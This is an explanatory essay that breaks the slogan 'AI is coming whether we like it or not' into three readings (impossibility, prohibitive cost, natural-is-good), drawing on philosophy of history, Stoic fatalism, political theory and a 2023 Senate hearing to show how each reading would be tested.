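# What "natural or necessary" means in claims that AI development cannot be slowed or directed

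## What is meant by saying that AI cannot be slowed or directed

"AI is coming whether we like it or not" is an inevitability claim, a statement that the development of artificial intelligence (AI), or some form or pace of it, will happen and that nobody can slow, stop or direct it. Slowing AI development means delaying more capable systems. Directing it means influencing which systems people build and what they use them for. Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, gives examples of such claims. Advocates tell firms that they will fall behind without AI, teachers that students who cannot use it will struggle to find work, and governments that China and Russia are already investing in AI weapons. Such language predates current AI systems. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) objected to commentators who spoke "straight-faced about ineluctable forces" when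 they described the technology of the coming century.

Eisikovits, a philosopher at UMass Boston, thinks the argument is essentially the same across all these fields: the time for scepticism is over, and people can learn to use AI or miss the future it shapes. But people who say that AI is coming whether we like it or not can mean quite different things. An engineer might mean that stopping it is impossible, because so many groups know how to build these systems that no government or company could hold them all back. A defence minister who could close her country's AI programme tomorrow might mean that doing so would hand its rivals a military lead. A futurist who regards machine intelligence as the next step in evolution might mean that it would be wrong to stand in the way.

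### The three readings

On the **impossibility reading**, no action available to the people in question would change the outcome. A single available action that would change it is enough to make the claim false. If the governments that host the largest data centres could shut them down, and doing so would delay the next generation of systems by a few years, then slowing AI is possible, even if everyone would hate the result. Someone who says "impossible" but means only that no sensible government would do this is making a different claim, that the consequences of slowing AI would be too bad to accept.

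On the **prohibitive-cost reading**, people could change the outcome, but doing so would cause losses that are too great to justify or that nobody will accept. The first claim is a judgement that the losses from slowing AI (in money, delayed medicines or military position, say) outweigh the harm that slowing would prevent. The second is a prediction about behaviour, and it can be true even when the first is false. For example, two countries might each be glad to halt if the other did, but neither will go first. A joint halt would be worthwhile for both, yet it does not happen. The prediction might stop being true if each country found a way to check on the other. Assessing a claim of this kind therefore requires a specific plan for slowing AI and some account of who would bear the losses.

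On the **natural-is-good reading**, the claim is that AI's advance is part of the natural course of things and is therefore right, or at least wrong to resist. The argument needs a descriptive premise, that AI's advance is natural in some sense the speaker can spell out, and a moral premise, that whatever is natural in that sense deserves acceptance. It fails if either is false. It doesn't depend on whether anyone could stop AI, since a futurist can grant that a treaty could easily end AI research next year and still hold that signing it would be wrong. Nor does being unstoppable make something good, as we can see from earthquakes, which nobody approves of just because we can't prevent them.

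Much enthusiasm for AI falls outside this last reading. Someone who wants AI to advance because it will cure diseases is arguing from its benefits and from the harm that slowing it would do by delaying cures. The natural-is-good reading applies only when the speaker rests the case on nature, evolution or destiny as such.

The prohibitive-cost reading implies that slowing AI development is possible, so nobody can consistently hold both it and the impossibility reading about the same people and the same outcome. The natural-is-good reading is compatible with either.

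### Where the distinction comes from

Philosophers found much the same ambiguity in the word "natural" decades ago, in arguments about gender. Sally Haslanger notes in *Ontology and Social Construction* (1995) that people who consider something natural also tend to consider it inevitable, appropriate, or even good. Inevitability concerns what can happen, while appropriateness and goodness concern what ought to happen, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. This distinction yields the impossibility reading and the natural-is-good reading, but not the prohibitive-cost reading.

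*The Social Construction of What?* (Hacking 1999) examines why critics describe things as social constructions, drawing on books about subjects from authorship to Zulu nationalism. These critics tend to hold that the thing in question, X, need not have existed or need not be as it is. Very often they add that X is quite bad, and that we would be much better off if it were abolished or radically changed. Hacking gives these claims a precondition, numbered zero, that people now take X for granted and X "appears to be inevitable". Without that condition, there is nothing to argue about. Hacking remarks that a book on the social construction of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would likely be silly, because everyone knows that the bank came out of particular arrangements that could have been different.

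The precondition helps identify which belief about AI a critic needs to challenge. Everyone knows that engineers build AI systems and investors pay for them, so a critic who says that AI is a human product is saying nothing new. But many people do take for granted that development will continue at about its present speed, whoever is doing it. Hacking makes a similar distinction about the economy. A country's economy in a given year is obviously the result of historical events, but the idea of "the economy" as something that rises and falls, and that we must all worry about, seems unavoidable until someone asks where it came from.

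A denaturalization argument is an argument that something people take as natural or necessary depends on human choices and arrangements, and so could be different. Hacking's example is motherhood. Bearing a child is biological, but the rules about how a mother should feel and behave come from history and ideology. A mother who learns this need not feel quite so guilty about breaking those rules.

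Hacking points out one limit on such an argument, which is that a thing can turn out not to have been inevitable without being bad. A critic who shows that people could slow AI therefore still needs to give a reason to slow it. The futurist makes the opposite inference, from how things naturally go to how they should go, and also needs an extra premise.

The question of what would be lost by slowing technology arises more clearly in a dispute within the study of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticises what it calls the field's techno-utopian approach. Adherents of this approach believe that a maximally developed technological future could hold enormous value, and they count failure to reach it as an existential catastrophe. According to the paper, key texts in this tradition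 treat regulating or stopping technological progress as "deeply difficult, undesirable, or outright impossible". The paper adds that these texts tend to present dangers as the result of nearly autonomous progress, and rarely examine who or what is driving it.

Those adjectives do not match the three readings one to one. "Outright impossible" is the impossibility reading, and "deeply difficult" usually refers to what people would have to give up to slow or direct AI. "Undesirable" is also mostly about what would be given up, rather than about the natural being good, since a writer who opposes stopping because the future would be so valuable is objecting to a loss.

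Cremer and Kemp trace the attitude to several sources:

- The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that if technological development does not cease, people will in the long run obtain all important basic capabilities.
- Other writers hold that military and economic competition selects for technologies that confer a strategic advantage, so that somebody will almost certainly build them.
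- Many people in the effective altruism movement, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, set the control of technology aside because they think efforts at it would make little headway.

Cremer and Kemp say that in each case writers stop considering a halt and instead recommend speeding some technologies up and slowing others down so that they arrive in the safest order. They object that nobody has fully explained why this should be more workable than a ban. Their account of the advice seems fair, but it groups together arguments that need separate replies. Bostrom's conjecture begins with an "if", so it cannot show that development is unable to stop. The argument from competition is mostly about what states will give up, so a reply has to address their incentives.

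### Technological determinism and its three versions

Critics often describe claims that AI is inevitable as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. The term is used mainly by critics, who apply it to views that have little in common. In 1990, the political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted these views into normative, nomological and unintended-consequences accounts. He returned to the three accounts in a 1994 volume of essays on the history of technology, reviewed in The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*

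A nomological account (from the Greek for "law") claims that technological causes and social effects are linked in a law-like way. The usual example is Heilbroner's 1967 article *Do Machines Make History?*, which opens with Karl Marx's line that the hand-mill gives society the feudal lord and the steam-mill gives it the industrial capitalist. Bimber defined "technological" and "determinism" strictly and concluded that only nomological accounts qualify as technological determinism. He then used the dispute over Marx as a test case, found that a theory of history that met his definition would be implausible, and recommended dropping the term from the debate.

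This version is the closest to the impossibility reading, but nomological determinism, as Bimber describes it, concerns what technology does to society, while the engineer's claim concerns whether the technology will arrive at all. The engineer's claim requires no law of history. It could rest on an ordinary political fact, such as there being too many competitors to police. Heilbroner did make a claim about arrival, but according to Brian Martin's review of the same volume, he held that technology develops in a single direction under capitalism, and only under capitalism, because the market operates autonomously. Anyone who thinks a society could restrain its markets can therefore accept Heilbroner's argument and reject the engineer's. In his later chapter for the volume, Heilbroner retreated to a "soft determinism" in which technology and society shape each other.

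Bimber's normative version describes a society that has let efficiency and productivity replace ethical and political debate, so that technology appears to run by itself. Despite its name, it does not claim that technology ought to advance. The futurist has an answer to whether AI's advance is good, but people in this society have stopped asking. Their situation is closer to "nobody will pay" than to natural-is-good, and they could reverse it by taking up the question again.

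The unintended-consequences version holds that technology escapes control because its makers and users cannot foresee what it will do. This bears more on directing AI than on slowing it, since a government might be able to halt a line of research even if it could not predict or steer the effects of letting it proceed. Bimber did not count this version as determinism. A good reason not to is that people may have been able to prevent an effect even if nobody foresaw it.

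In the same volume, the historian Thomas Hughes describes "technological momentum", the inertia that large technical systems build up over time. This concept is closer to a prohibitive-cost claim than any of the three versions, none of which is about cost itself. Hughes held that social choices best explain how young systems behave and that determinism describes mature ones better. On this view, changing course gets harder as a system grows, so a prohibitive-cost claim that is false of a young system may become true later.

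Calling someone a determinist is therefore a limited criticism. Martin reports that it is hard to find any historian of technology who subscribes to the nomological version, which is a serious problem for claims that depend on it, but the minister's and the futurist's claims do not. Belief in determinism can still matter even where the theory is false. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) takes as its motto a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that the belief has real consequences when influential people hold it. For example, people who are sure nobody can slow AI might not try, and the prediction that nobody will make the sacrifices needed to slow it would then come true partly because they believed it.

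### Why the reading matters in practice

Each reading of the claim needs a different kind of answer. If a speaker argues that AI cannot be slowed or directed because no society has ever held back a valuable technology, one good historical counterexample removes that reason. If the argument is that it would require too much sacrifice, the answer is a plan specifying who would give up what, for how long and in return for what. If the argument is that AI's advance is natural and therefore right, only a moral argument can answer it.

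Eisikovits's own reply contains several of these answers. He recalls that smartphones and social media came to seem a fact of life, until evidence of harm to teenagers accumulated and school districts across the United States began to ban phones. This precedent shows that people can reverse a habit they had taken for settled, although school bans restrict the use of phones without stopping companies from developing them. He also cites a July 2024 report in *The Economist* that AI had so far had almost no economic impact. The report is too old to settle anything about AI now, but it is the right kind of evidence against people who tell firms that they must take part. He warns that AI companies profit when the public sees their product as inevitable, which is a reason to check their claims carefully but does not make any of them false.

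Eisikovits concedes that the national security argument for investment has force. He objects that it leaves out the harm AI weapons would do to countries too poor to join the race, and that it plays down the chance of agreeing on limits with adversaries. The minister's calculation omits the harm to poor countries. An agreement would also change the plan under discussion from one state slowing alone to the leading states slowing together, and what a state would lose by slowing alone is a poor guide to what it would lose by slowing with the others.

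Speakers make a mistake, which can be called a shift between readings, when they defend an inevitability claim in one reading and draw a conclusion that only another reading supports. The minister would make this mistake if she argued that her country would lose its military position in a halt and then concluded that there was nothing to decide. Her argument, if it is sound, shows that one option has a serious drawback, and weighing such options is an ordinary part of deciding. Her critics make a similar mistake when they answer her with a list of technologies that states have given up. She never denied that states can give up technologies, so the list counts against her argument only if it shows that some of them did so despite a comparable loss.

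The futurist never said that stopping AI was impossible or expensive, so the phone bans or a cheaper plan would not persuade him. Someone who disagrees with him has to argue that AI's advance is not natural in the sense his argument requires, or that being natural in that sense is no reason to let it happen.

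## Stating the claim in full: what cannot be changed, by whom and by when

An engineer who tells a reporter that nobody can stop AI has left a good deal out. He could be thinking of machines that match people at every kind of mental work, or of somewhat better chatbots. He could mean this decade or eventually, and his "nobody" might cover his own employer or every government on Earth. Until he settles these points, neither he nor anyone else can say what evidence would prove him wrong. A complete inevitability claim fills in four blanks:

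> Outcome O will occur by time T, whatever actors A do, within the range of conditions R.

The actors A are the people whose choices, according to the speaker, make no difference. The range of conditions R covers the policies and circumstances under which the speaker still expects O to occur. The claim is that O occurs by T for every action open to A and every condition in R, so one exception refutes it.

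A claim of this form is stronger, and so harder to defend, when T is earlier, O is described in more detail, A includes more people, and R includes more circumstances. Proving a strong version also proves the weaker ones, but not the reverse.

### The date

The date is the easiest part of the claim to leave out. borretti.me's *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay against the belief that artificial superintelligence is inevitable, objects that "inevitable" without a date covers the entire future of humanity, and that almost anything will happen over so long a time, including human extinction. A speaker can then start from the plausible thought that humans won't be the dominant intelligence in a million years and end by recommending that we build superintelligent machines today. The essay compares this to asking "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" It suggests writing "n-inevitable",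 where n is a number of years, so that someone might call human-level AI 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable.

The undated and dated claims need quite different evidence. Believing that human-level AI will arrive at some point requires little more than believing that it is physically possible and that people will keep trying to build it. The essay accepts much of this. Evolution produced brains without being able to plan ahead, so engineers can probably do better in the long run. But we can't tell from the physics of computation whether they will do it this decade. That depends on investment, chips and electricity, and governments can affect all three.

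### The actors

Even if no company or state can slow AI development alone (unilateral slowing), all the leading ones might be able to slow it together (joint slowing). Similarly, if two lamps light a room and either is enough to keep it lit, each lamp's owner can truthfully say that the room will stay lit whatever she does, but the two owners together can make it dark. If one laboratory stops, its rivals can carry on. If one state stops, the effect depends on how much of the world's capacity it controls. If all the leading states stop, there may be nobody left who could reach the outcome by the same date.

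According to an essay on borretti.me, the frontier of AI is too centralised to be inevitable. The essay counts two frontier companies, both in the same city and both spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and says that only America and China are in the race. That count is hard to reconcile with China's place in it. Still, if there are few serious competitors, an agreement to slow down would need few parties, which is a good reason to doubt that slowing down together is impossible. The essay also says that researchers constantly move between companies and that the companies have adopted the same methods at about the same time. This makes each company easy to replace and is evidence that a single laboratory could change very little by stopping, as many people inside the laboratories believe.

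Anyone left out of A becomes part of R. When the head of a laboratory says that others will build the technology if her company doesn't, she is treating her rivals' behaviour as a circumstance, which is reasonable from her position. A legislature with authority over all of those companies can't make the same argument, because it can decide whether they build the technology.

### Slowing, stopping and directing

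Slowing AI delays outcome O, stopping it for good means that O never happens, and directing it replaces O with another outcome. Governments might direct AI, for example, by paying for specialised systems that design drugs, which engineers might then build instead of general-purpose systems. A person can consistently believe that one of these is possible and another isn't, so evidence that one is impossible needs checking before anyone uses it against the others.

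Stopping AI development for good is much harder than slowing it, because a permanent ban has to survive every change of government and every new generation. Suppose, as an illustration, that a worldwide ban has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in any given decade. Its chance of lasting a century is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. It will almost certainly fail eventually, but on average it would last about a hundred years. Someone who says "you can't stop AI" may be right about this ban, but would be very wrong to infer that it is useless for slowing AI.

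A government might also be able to direct AI research even if it could not reduce the total amount. If it restricted one kind of AI research, companies would hire the same people to do another kind, but the government could still decide which kind.

### What might have made the difference

People find the range of conditions, R, the hardest blank to fill. If R includes the impact of a large asteroid, no claim of inevitability about AI this century is true. If R includes only present conditions, the claim amounts to saying that nothing will change unless something changes. The interesting claims use a range between these extremes, and people who argue about inevitability often assume different ranges without noticing.

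Denying that something was inevitable makes sense only given some view of what might have made it turn out differently. The philosopher Ron Mallon makes this point in *A Field Guide to Social Construction* (2007), a survey of what people mean when they call something socially constructed. Hacking's formula, that X need not have existed, also does not specify what might have made the difference. A critic who says that the present course of AI was not inevitable should be able to name a law, an investment decision or a habit of thought that could have been different, and say roughly what would have followed.

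Mallon borrows a tool from biology for this, the norm of reaction. Biologists raise organisms with the same genes in different environments and plot some trait, such as height, against the environment. A flat line means the trait is the same across the whole range. Another line might be flat except where people adopt certain practices. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, fits the second pattern. A child who has it and eats any ordinary diet is likely to develop a severe intellectual disability. Where doctors test newborns and prescribe a diet very low in one amino acid, the child usually develops normally. Someone who had seen only ordinary diets would have called the disability inevitable, because it nearly was across that range.

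We can draw the same plot for AI, with the year a machine first matches people at most office work on the vertical axis and five policy settings on the horizontal axis. The dates that follow are illustrations, not forecasts.

1. Governments pass no new rules, and the machine arrives in 2035.
2. One leading laboratory stops. Its competitors hire its staff, and the machine still arrives in 2035.
3. One leading state limits the computing power that developers may use to train a model. The date moves to 2038.
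4. All the leading states adopt the same limit and inspect one another's data centres. The date moves to 2055.
5. Those states also ban general-purpose systems and pay developers to build specialised ones. The machine has not arrived by 2100.

The line is flat at first, rises a little at the third setting and then climbs steeply. An engineer who believes that AI will match office workers by 2040 whatever anyone does is right at the first three settings and wrong at the fourth. He and a supporter of a treaty might accept every point on this line and still disagree about the last two settings, which he regards as fantasy and she regards as the policy under discussion. They might instead disagree about the line itself, because he thinks that smuggled chips and more efficient methods would defeat the limit and keep the line flat as far as the fourth setting. Evidence about enforcement could settle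 this second disagreement but not the first, which is about what states are willing to do.

People who argue from a trend usually leave R unspecified. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), by the philosopher Karl Popper, is the classic criticism of this habit, and the encyclopedia entry *Determinism in History* explains it clearly. A scientific law specifies what must happen if certain conditions hold. A trend is a fact about what has happened so far, and it need not continue. Astronomers can predict eclipses because they know the laws of motion and the starting conditions, and because hardly anything from outside disturbs the solar system. Someone who extends a line on a chart of AI capabilities has no such law. The trend may well continue, but to justify calling it inevitable, they would have to explain what has kept it going and under which policies that cause would persist.

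### Thick and thin descriptions

A description of an outcome is thin if it mentions few of the outcome's features and thick if it mentions many. "Machines that match human thought" is thin because it leaves open who builds them, how they work and when they arrive. "Large models built by a few firms at this pace" is thick. Many routes lead to the first outcome and few to the second, so the first can be far more robust. In the five-setting illustration, the thick outcome has already failed at the third setting, because any binding limit on training ends the present pace.

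Much of the evidence for inevitability supports only descriptions of the outcome that give little detail. The argument that engineers can eventually outdo evolution is about machines in general, and would hold equally well if universities built them slowly over two centuries. borretti.me adds that any trends people cite to show that superintelligence is destined would also support other futures, such as people uploading their minds to computers. A trend that fits several mutually exclusive outcomes can't show that any particular one has to happen.

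Whether an outcome is inevitable can depend on how specifically it is described. The Roman general Scipio would have died sooner or later under every condition we could list, but he would have been murdered only under some of them. Cicero, in *On Fate*, seems to deny that the description matters. He says that "Scipio will die by violence in his bedroom at night" is no less inevitable than "Scipio will die". He is discussing whether a true statement about the future can become false, and in that sense he is right, because if Scipio is in fact going to be murdered, it is already true that he will be. But a forecast about AI, like the statement about Scipio's murder, can be correct without its outcome ever having been inevitable.

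A compromise position holds that the broad outcome is fixed and people affect only the details. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov took this position about great individuals in history, who he thought could alter an event's timing or its less significant features. *Determinism in History* calls the compromise uneasy and says that such divisions often seem arbitrary. With AI, the supposedly lesser features include whether the systems arrive in ten years or fifty and whether two companies control them or two thousand. Most of the people who want to slow or direct AI care about these things, so they could accept the compromise and give up very little.

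### "Whatever people do" and "because of what people will do"

The claim that "AI will arrive whatever people do" is false if taken literally, because no machine will match human thought if nobody builds one. *Determinism in History* describes the same difficulty for fatalism, the belief that a fated event will occur no matter what we do to prevent it, since a revolution could hardly occur if nobody revolted. The entry concludes that the fatalist must mean that no earlier action could prevent the event. That claim is coherent, though the entry presents it as unbelievable.

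Ancient philosophers worked out the error through what they called the idle argument. In Cicero's version, you are fated either to recover from an illness or not to, and the fated outcome will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Cicero observes that the argument works just as well without the word "fate", if we start instead from the premise that it has been true from all eternity either that you will recover or that you won't. In that form it applies to any forecast. By the same reasoning, either AI will match human thought by 2040 or it won't, so there is no point in having a policy.

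Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC who believed in fate, replied that many events are fated only together with the actions that produce them. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, we can't add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman", because his sleeping with a woman is fated too. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he must have an opponent. In the same way, you may be fated to recover *by* calling a doctor. The mistake in the idle argument is the step from "you will recover" to "you will recover whatever you do".

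Chrysippus contrasted these with simple facts, which hold regardless of what the person does. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a given day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls the example quite inapt, since the time of Socrates' death depends on what he does, and suspects that Cicero mixed up his examples. "Socrates will die someday" would have been a better example. Adding the date changes the claim from one about something no action could prevent to one about something that depends on action. Many claims about AI change in the same way when a date is added.

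The sceptic Carneades was not satisfied with Chrysippus's answer. According to Cicero, he argued that if earlier causes fix every event, they also fix whether you call the doctor, and then nothing is in our power. That is a different worry from whether calling the doctor makes a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* distinguishes effective agency, the ability to act so as to get what one wants, from the conditions for moral responsibility. Chrysippus's reply protects effective agency, because the doctor's visit still makes a difference even if something caused it. Effective agency is all we need for a claim about AI, since we can find out whether a limit on training would delay a system without solving the problem of free will.

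Marxists faced the idle argument as a practical objection. The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky asked why workers should struggle for socialism if economic development would bring it anyway. *Why Socialism is inevitable. The Marxian view*, a socialist article from 1931, answered that capitalism does not turn into socialism without the workers' conscious effort. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a more exact answer in a footnote to his book on Marx, which Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) and Left Voice quote. He wrote that insofar as the revolution is inevitable for Marx, it is inevitable "not despite what men may do, but because of" what rational people will predictably do. Cohen returned to the problem at length in *Historical Inevitability and Human Agency in Marxism* (1986).

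The most common argument that AI is inevitable has this structure too. Companies and states build AI because each expects the others to keep building it. In this argument, AI arrives *because of* what people will do, so the claim is only as robust as those expectations, which could change if rivals had a way to check on each other. Jacobin adds that claims about causes are often claims about probability. "Companies in this position usually build" is easier to support than "they must", but it does not justify the word "inevitable".

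One part of the idle argument still holds. If enough others are going to build AI, a single company's refusal may make no difference, just as one worker's absence would not have decided a revolution. This is again a point about unilateral slowing, and it gives no reason to think that nobody can influence what the others do. *Prediction and Politics* (MacIntyre, 1963) opens with a complaint by a correspondent, P. Sedgwick, about people who think "economic inevitables" are "unworthy targets for opposition". If an outcome depends on people's actions, opposing it can change those actions.

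### "Cannot" and "will not"

A defence minister may be sure that no leading state will slow its AI programme. If she then says that they cannot, she has moved from predicting what states will do to claiming what they are able to do. *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (Estlund 2011) examines this step in arguments about justice. People often reject a demanding standard because nobody will live up to it. Estlund replies that the failure might count against people's behaviour and not against the standard. His opponent can answer that perhaps we know in advance that people won't do something because they can't.

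Estlund replies with the example of Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road because this is easier than disposing of it properly. Bill wishes he had more willpower, but he can't bring himself to change. Estlund says Bill is still able to take his rubbish out and is still required to. Nina and Kim have the same excuse and get the same answer, as would everyone else who offered it. If being unwilling doesn't make one person unable to do something, it doesn't make everyone unable when they all share the same motive.

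Wiens (2015) uses Estlund's own analysis of ability against him, arguing that what people can bring themselves to do does limit what justice demands of them. In *Reply to Wiens*, Estlund (2015) maintains that being unable to bring yourself to do something does not entail being unable to do it. Southwood thinks that Estlund's objection to appeals to human nature fails, but that its failure suggests a better way to resist them. Estlund makes an exception to his view for clinical conditions such as phobias and addictions.

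This dispute is about moral duties. To assess an inevitability claim, we only need to distinguish what people are unable to do from what they are unwilling to do. A company that keeps training larger models because it fears its competitors does not have a phobia. Its motive is a soft constraint, which people can change through laws, contracts or treaties, unlike a hard constraint such as a law of physics.

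Bill can remove his rubbish whatever Nina does with hers, but a laboratory may be unable to delay AI by itself, because the outcome also depends on other laboratories. It can still slow its own work. So the head of a laboratory can be right to say "we cannot delay AI" and wrong to say "we cannot slow down". All the laboratories and their governments together cannot use the excuse that others will carry on, and the remaining obstacle is mostly unwillingness.

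A well-supported prediction that states will not slow AI development still matters a great deal, because anyone planning for the next ten years should probably plan for what states are likely to do. But the prediction belongs to the prohibitive-cost reading (nobody will accept what slowing down would require), and it is strange for the minister to make it about her own government. When she says that her country will never slow down, she is announcing a decision, and her colleagues can ask her to defend it.

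### From a slogan to three claims

"AI is coming whether we like it or not" fills in none of the blanks. Here are three ways of completing it.

| | Outcome (O) | Date (T) | Actors (A) | Conditions (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Machines match people at most mental work | 2200 | Any one company | Research continues elsewhere and no global catastrophe occurs |
| Middling | The same | 2040 | Any one state | Other leading states carry on, and chips keep improving |
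| Strong | A few firms reach that level with large models at the present pace | 2030 | All leading states together | Any policy those states are able to carry out |

The weak claim is probably true if such machines are possible. To refute it, someone would have to find a company whose withdrawal would hold everyone else back until 2200.

The middling claim is much less secure, because a single exception would disprove it. A state that hosts most of the leading companies, or controls the supply of advanced chips, might push the date past 2040, even though a small country with no large data centres could not move it. Whether such a state could do so depends on how quickly other states could replace what it provides.

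The strong claim is very hard to believe, because the leading states could cap the size of training runs inside their own borders, and an effective cap would end the present pace. A defender of the claim can argue that the states are unable to enforce a cap, which would make past cases in which states gave up a technology relevant evidence. Otherwise, he can limit R to policies that the states are likely to adopt, which replaces "cannot" with "will not".

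To show that its own withdrawal would be futile, a company needs something like the weak claim, with a closer date if it cares about delay. A government needs something close to the strong claim to show that a treaty would be futile. Evidence for the weak claim is far easier to find, but it does not support the government's argument.

Several mistakes come up repeatedly when people fill in the form, or decline to:

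- **No date.** A forecaster who names no year can never be wrong, since every year without the machine is compatible with its arriving later.
- **An undefined "we".** "We can't stop it" may be true when a programmer says it about herself and her friends. When a legislator repeats it, the word takes in people who write the laws.
- **Leaving oneself out.** A chief executive who says that AI will arrive regardless is partly forecasting what his own company will do next year.
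- **Changing the outcome halfway.** Critics do this as well as enthusiasts. Showing that today's companies and methods could have been different does not show that machines will never match human thought.
- **Treating delay as failure.** "It would only put things off by ten years" is sometimes an objection to a policy meant to stop AI for good. If the policy was meant to slow AI down, ten years is what its supporters were asking for.

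## Finding out which reading a speaker relies on

At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked three witnesses whether AI developers should pause for six months. Christina Montgomery of IBM replied that she was not sure "how practical it is to pause". According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Hawley then changed the subject, so nobody learned what she meant. She might have thought that no one could make every developer stop, that stopping would cost too much, or that the companies would refuse.

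Five tests help identify the reading behind a remark like this. The table shows the answer we would expect from someone who holds each reading.

| Test | Impossibility | Prohibitive cost | Natural is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: which full sentence does the speaker accept? | Nothing these people could do would change the outcome | They could change it, but the price is too high or nobody will pay it | It is part of the natural course of things, so they should let it happen |
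| Precedent: what does the speaker say about a technology that people restrained? | The restraint didn't really work, or couldn't work for AI | It worked, but the price for AI would be higher | It worked, and that was a loss |
| Free brake: would the speaker slow AI if it cost nothing and everyone complied? | Yes or no | Yes | No |
| Conclusion: what does the speaker recommend? | Don't waste effort trying | Don't pay this price | Don't resist |
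| Conduct: does the speaker work to prevent a slowdown? | No, since there is nothing to prevent | Often | Often |

### Paraphrase

The most direct test is to write three versions of the claim, one for each reading, with the same outcome, date, actors and conditions, and ask the speaker which she accepts. If she picks the prohibitive-cost version, she has conceded that slowing AI is possible, and her critics no longer have to prove it.

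Some speakers will reject all three. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came close to this when Hawley asked him the same question. He said that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, and that it was not yet training GPT-5, so he evidently thought his own company could wait. He objected to the design of the pause because he didn't know what anyone would do when the six months ran out, and he preferred audits and safety standards that a model must pass. His objection fits the prohibitive-cost reading only in the weak sense that he thought this pause would achieve too little to be worth having.

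Asking speakers which reading they rely on is more reliable than inferring it from their vocabulary. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes Michael Rothschild, a former Princeton professor who thought capitalism inevitable, as saying that it is a waste of time to be for or against "a natural phenomenon". Rothschild's point is that opposition, and presumably support, is futile. This is the impossibility reading, although his wording sounds like the natural-is-good reading.

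Asking speakers what they mean may not reveal which reading they rely on, because many people who repeat a slogan have never decided what they mean by it. They may choose on the spot whichever answer sounds most respectable. For example, they might say "it would cost too much" because that is easier to defend in public than "it would be wrong to interfere with evolution".

### Precedent

Suppose we point out that many countries ban human cloning. The engineer who thinks AI unstoppable will probably question the example, perhaps by saying that the bans survive only because hardly anyone wants to clone a person. The defence minister can accept that the bans work and reply that no country gave up a military lead by adopting one. The futurist may say that the bans were a mistake.

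The most common reply is that AI is different because it is so much more valuable, and it takes a second question to find out what the speaker means by this. If she means that somebody would always evade a ban on something so valuable, she is defending the impossibility reading. But she may mean that we would lose more by giving AI up, which is a claim about the drawbacks of a ban rather than whether one is possible.

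People can also give the expected answer for unrelated reasons. A historian may dispute an example only because it gets the history wrong. Someone who reveres nature may approve of the cloning bans because they think cloning is unnatural, and still believe that the growth of machine intelligence is natural.

### The free brake

One test is to ask whether a speaker would slow AI development if doing so had no drawbacks and every company and state complied. The minister gladly would, since her only objection was that her country's rivals would carry on. The futurist would not. We learn little from the engineer's answer, because he can think AI unstoppable and either welcome or dread it. The test therefore mainly separates the second reading from the third.

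A doctor who hopes that AI will cure diseases may refuse even a brake described as "at no cost" because it would delay the cures, which is itself a loss. A questioner can therefore first ask the speaker to suppose only that everyone complies, and then to suppose as well that medicines and other benefits would arrive just as soon by another route and that no government would gain dangerous powers by operating the brake. A speaker who refuses at first and then agrees was weighing losses, while one who still refuses is probably relying on the idea that AI's advance is right in itself.

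Opinion polls rarely ask the question this way. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports that in a 2026 CNBC survey, 52 per cent of registered US voters said companies should pause advanced AI until Congress passes relevant rules, while 32 per cent preferred to continue. The 32 per cent could include people who expect China to carry on, people who want the benefits soon and people who think it is wrong to hold back progress. A free-brake question would separate some of these groups.

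Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a related check in *The Reversal Test* (2006), an article on whether to enhance human intelligence. They noticed that many people who oppose raising intelligence would also oppose lowering it. Such people seem to believe that the present level is about the best available, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Bostrom and Ord therefore suggest asking anyone who thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction whether it would also be bad to change it in the other. If she says yes, she should explain why the present value is so good. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

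If someone would refuse to slow AI development even if slowing it had no drawbacks, we can ask whether she would speed it up on the same terms. If she would, she wants more speed, and we can ask what for. If she wouldn't, she has to explain why the present pace, which depends on the supply of chips and on investors' opinions this year, is the right one. If she answers "It is the natural pace", she is clearly relying on the natural-is-good reading. A critic who opposes any system more capable than today's but wouldn't give up today's either would also find it awkward to explain why the present level of capability is the right one.

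Preferring the present pace can still be reasonable. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that change may bring transition costs or new risks, and people have made plans around what they expect. The reversal test leaves these drawbacks in place, whereas the free brake removes them by stipulation. The reversal test is also designed to detect a bias, which a person may have whichever reading she holds.

A speaker risks little by answering either question. An executive can safely say that he would love to slow down if everyone else did, because he won't have to act on it unless the others offer to slow down too.

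### Conclusion

When the speaker can't be questioned, her recommendation may be the best evidence of which reading she relies on. "So firms should prepare" requires only a forecast that AI will keep advancing. "So negotiating a treaty would be pointless" follows only if the leading states couldn't change the outcome by acting together, or if they will never agree. "So we should embrace it" requires a reason to think the outcome is good, which neither of the first two readings provides.

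This test shows what the speaker needs to believe for her argument to work, but she may not believe it, because people often draw conclusions that don't follow. Some recommendations also fit every reading. For example, a government could refuse to sign a treaty because it would fail, because it would cost too much, or because it would interfere with the proper course of evolution. The test is most useful when the recommendation is specific about who should do what.

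### Conduct

People seldom spend money to prevent something they believe is impossible. If an investor says that no law can slow AI but pays for a campaign against legislators who write laws meant to slow it, we can reasonably ask whether he believes his own claim.

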